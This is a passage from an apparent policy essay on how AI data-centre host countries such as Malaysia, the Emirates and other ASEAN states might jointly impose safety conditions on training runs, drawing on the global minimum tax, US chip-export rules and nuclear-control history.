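If several hosts adopted the same condition, developers would have fewer places to go to avoid it, and Washington would find it harder to single out one host. But even together, all countries other than the United States and China had only about 11% of advanced AI computing in 2025. OPEC, by comparison, produces roughly a third of the world's crude oil.

Such a group could make a safety condition standard at the foreign sites that developers want when American electricity is scarce, though it could not stop them from training in the United States. It would need the Emirates, whose planned campus is far larger than any in Johor, and probably Malaysia. The Emirates depend on American approval for their chips, so they would take a large risk by joining a group that Washington opposed.

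Southeast Asia is an easier place to start. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand compete for many of the same projects, and all four are on the new American licence list. They belong to ASEAN, the regional association, whose leaders agreed in October 2025 to create an AI safety network. If the four countries shared a register of large sites and all required companies to give notice of training runs, a company could not avoid these rules by moving from Johor to Batam or Thailand. The countries would still have to agree on who inspects the sites, and the safety network has no power to make them do so.

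Members have little reason to drop a uniform condition that costs developers little. An expensive condition would be much harder to maintain, because the first member to drop it might win several large projects. The group could also reward developers by accepting one audit or test in every member country, which would cost them less than satisfying each government separately.

The global minimum tax shows what can happen when a home state objects to joint action. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits. Congress later considered retaliatory taxes against countries that applied the rules to American companies. In January 2026, the participating governments exempted American groups from the rules that let other countries tax profits earned outside their borders. Each country can still apply the minimum to profits earned on its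 own territory. Host states might likewise do better with a condition that covers only training on their territory than with one that covers a developer's work worldwide.

Most of the recent plans for coordination have come from the United States or concern something other than safety. In early 2026, Alper and Nellis described a draft American rule that would have required larger commitments for larger chip purchases. Foreign companies buying up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments, and installations of up to 200,000 could have required visits by US officials. For bigger purchases, officials considered requiring security guarantees or investment in American AI data centres. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

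Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025, brings together countries including Singapore, the UK, the Emirates and India to secure the AI supply chain. It shows that important hosts will coordinate when Washington leads, but it doesn't set rules for training runs. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for middle powers to cooperate so they would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers". He was proposing greater independence in AI, not a common safety condition for data centres.

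Chavez wants the United States to turn its separate Gulf agreements into an international framework with clearer oversight. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Transformer that offering chips with conditions attached could support "chips-for-peace-style" governance involving many countries. Hosts could use either plan to ask for safety terms, and the United States could use its supply of chips to enforce them. But the hosts would depend on the US government staying interested, and its interest has changed several times since 2023.

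The US government would probably welcome some host conditions more than others. The table compares the sample condition with what the United States already asks for. The last column is a judgement, since no host has tried the sample condition.

| Duty | Existing American position | Probable reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records and inspections | Chip rules and the Gulf agreements require similar checks | Support |
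| Protection of model weights | The Gulf agreements require physical and digital security | Support |
| Notice of a large training run | The US required it until January 2025 | Uncertain |
| Tests of unreleased models by a foreign institute | No known equivalent in the chip rules | Suspicion |
| Suspension of an American developer's run | None | Opposition |

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to notify it and get a permit before exporting or transshipping certain American AI chips, a rule that serves American aims. A host that added questions about AI training to a rule like this could present them as part of the same system. It would get useful information with less risk of retaliation, but it would also help Washington watch its own customers.

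Host states could recognise each other's registers and audits, each under its own law, much sooner than they could agree a formal treaty. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, note that seven years passed between the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material and the speech that started serious talks. Governments then took three years to negotiate the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency and another year to bring it into force. Bernabei and colleagues also expect countries that are building their own AI industries, including the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, to resist a global system that would restrict them.
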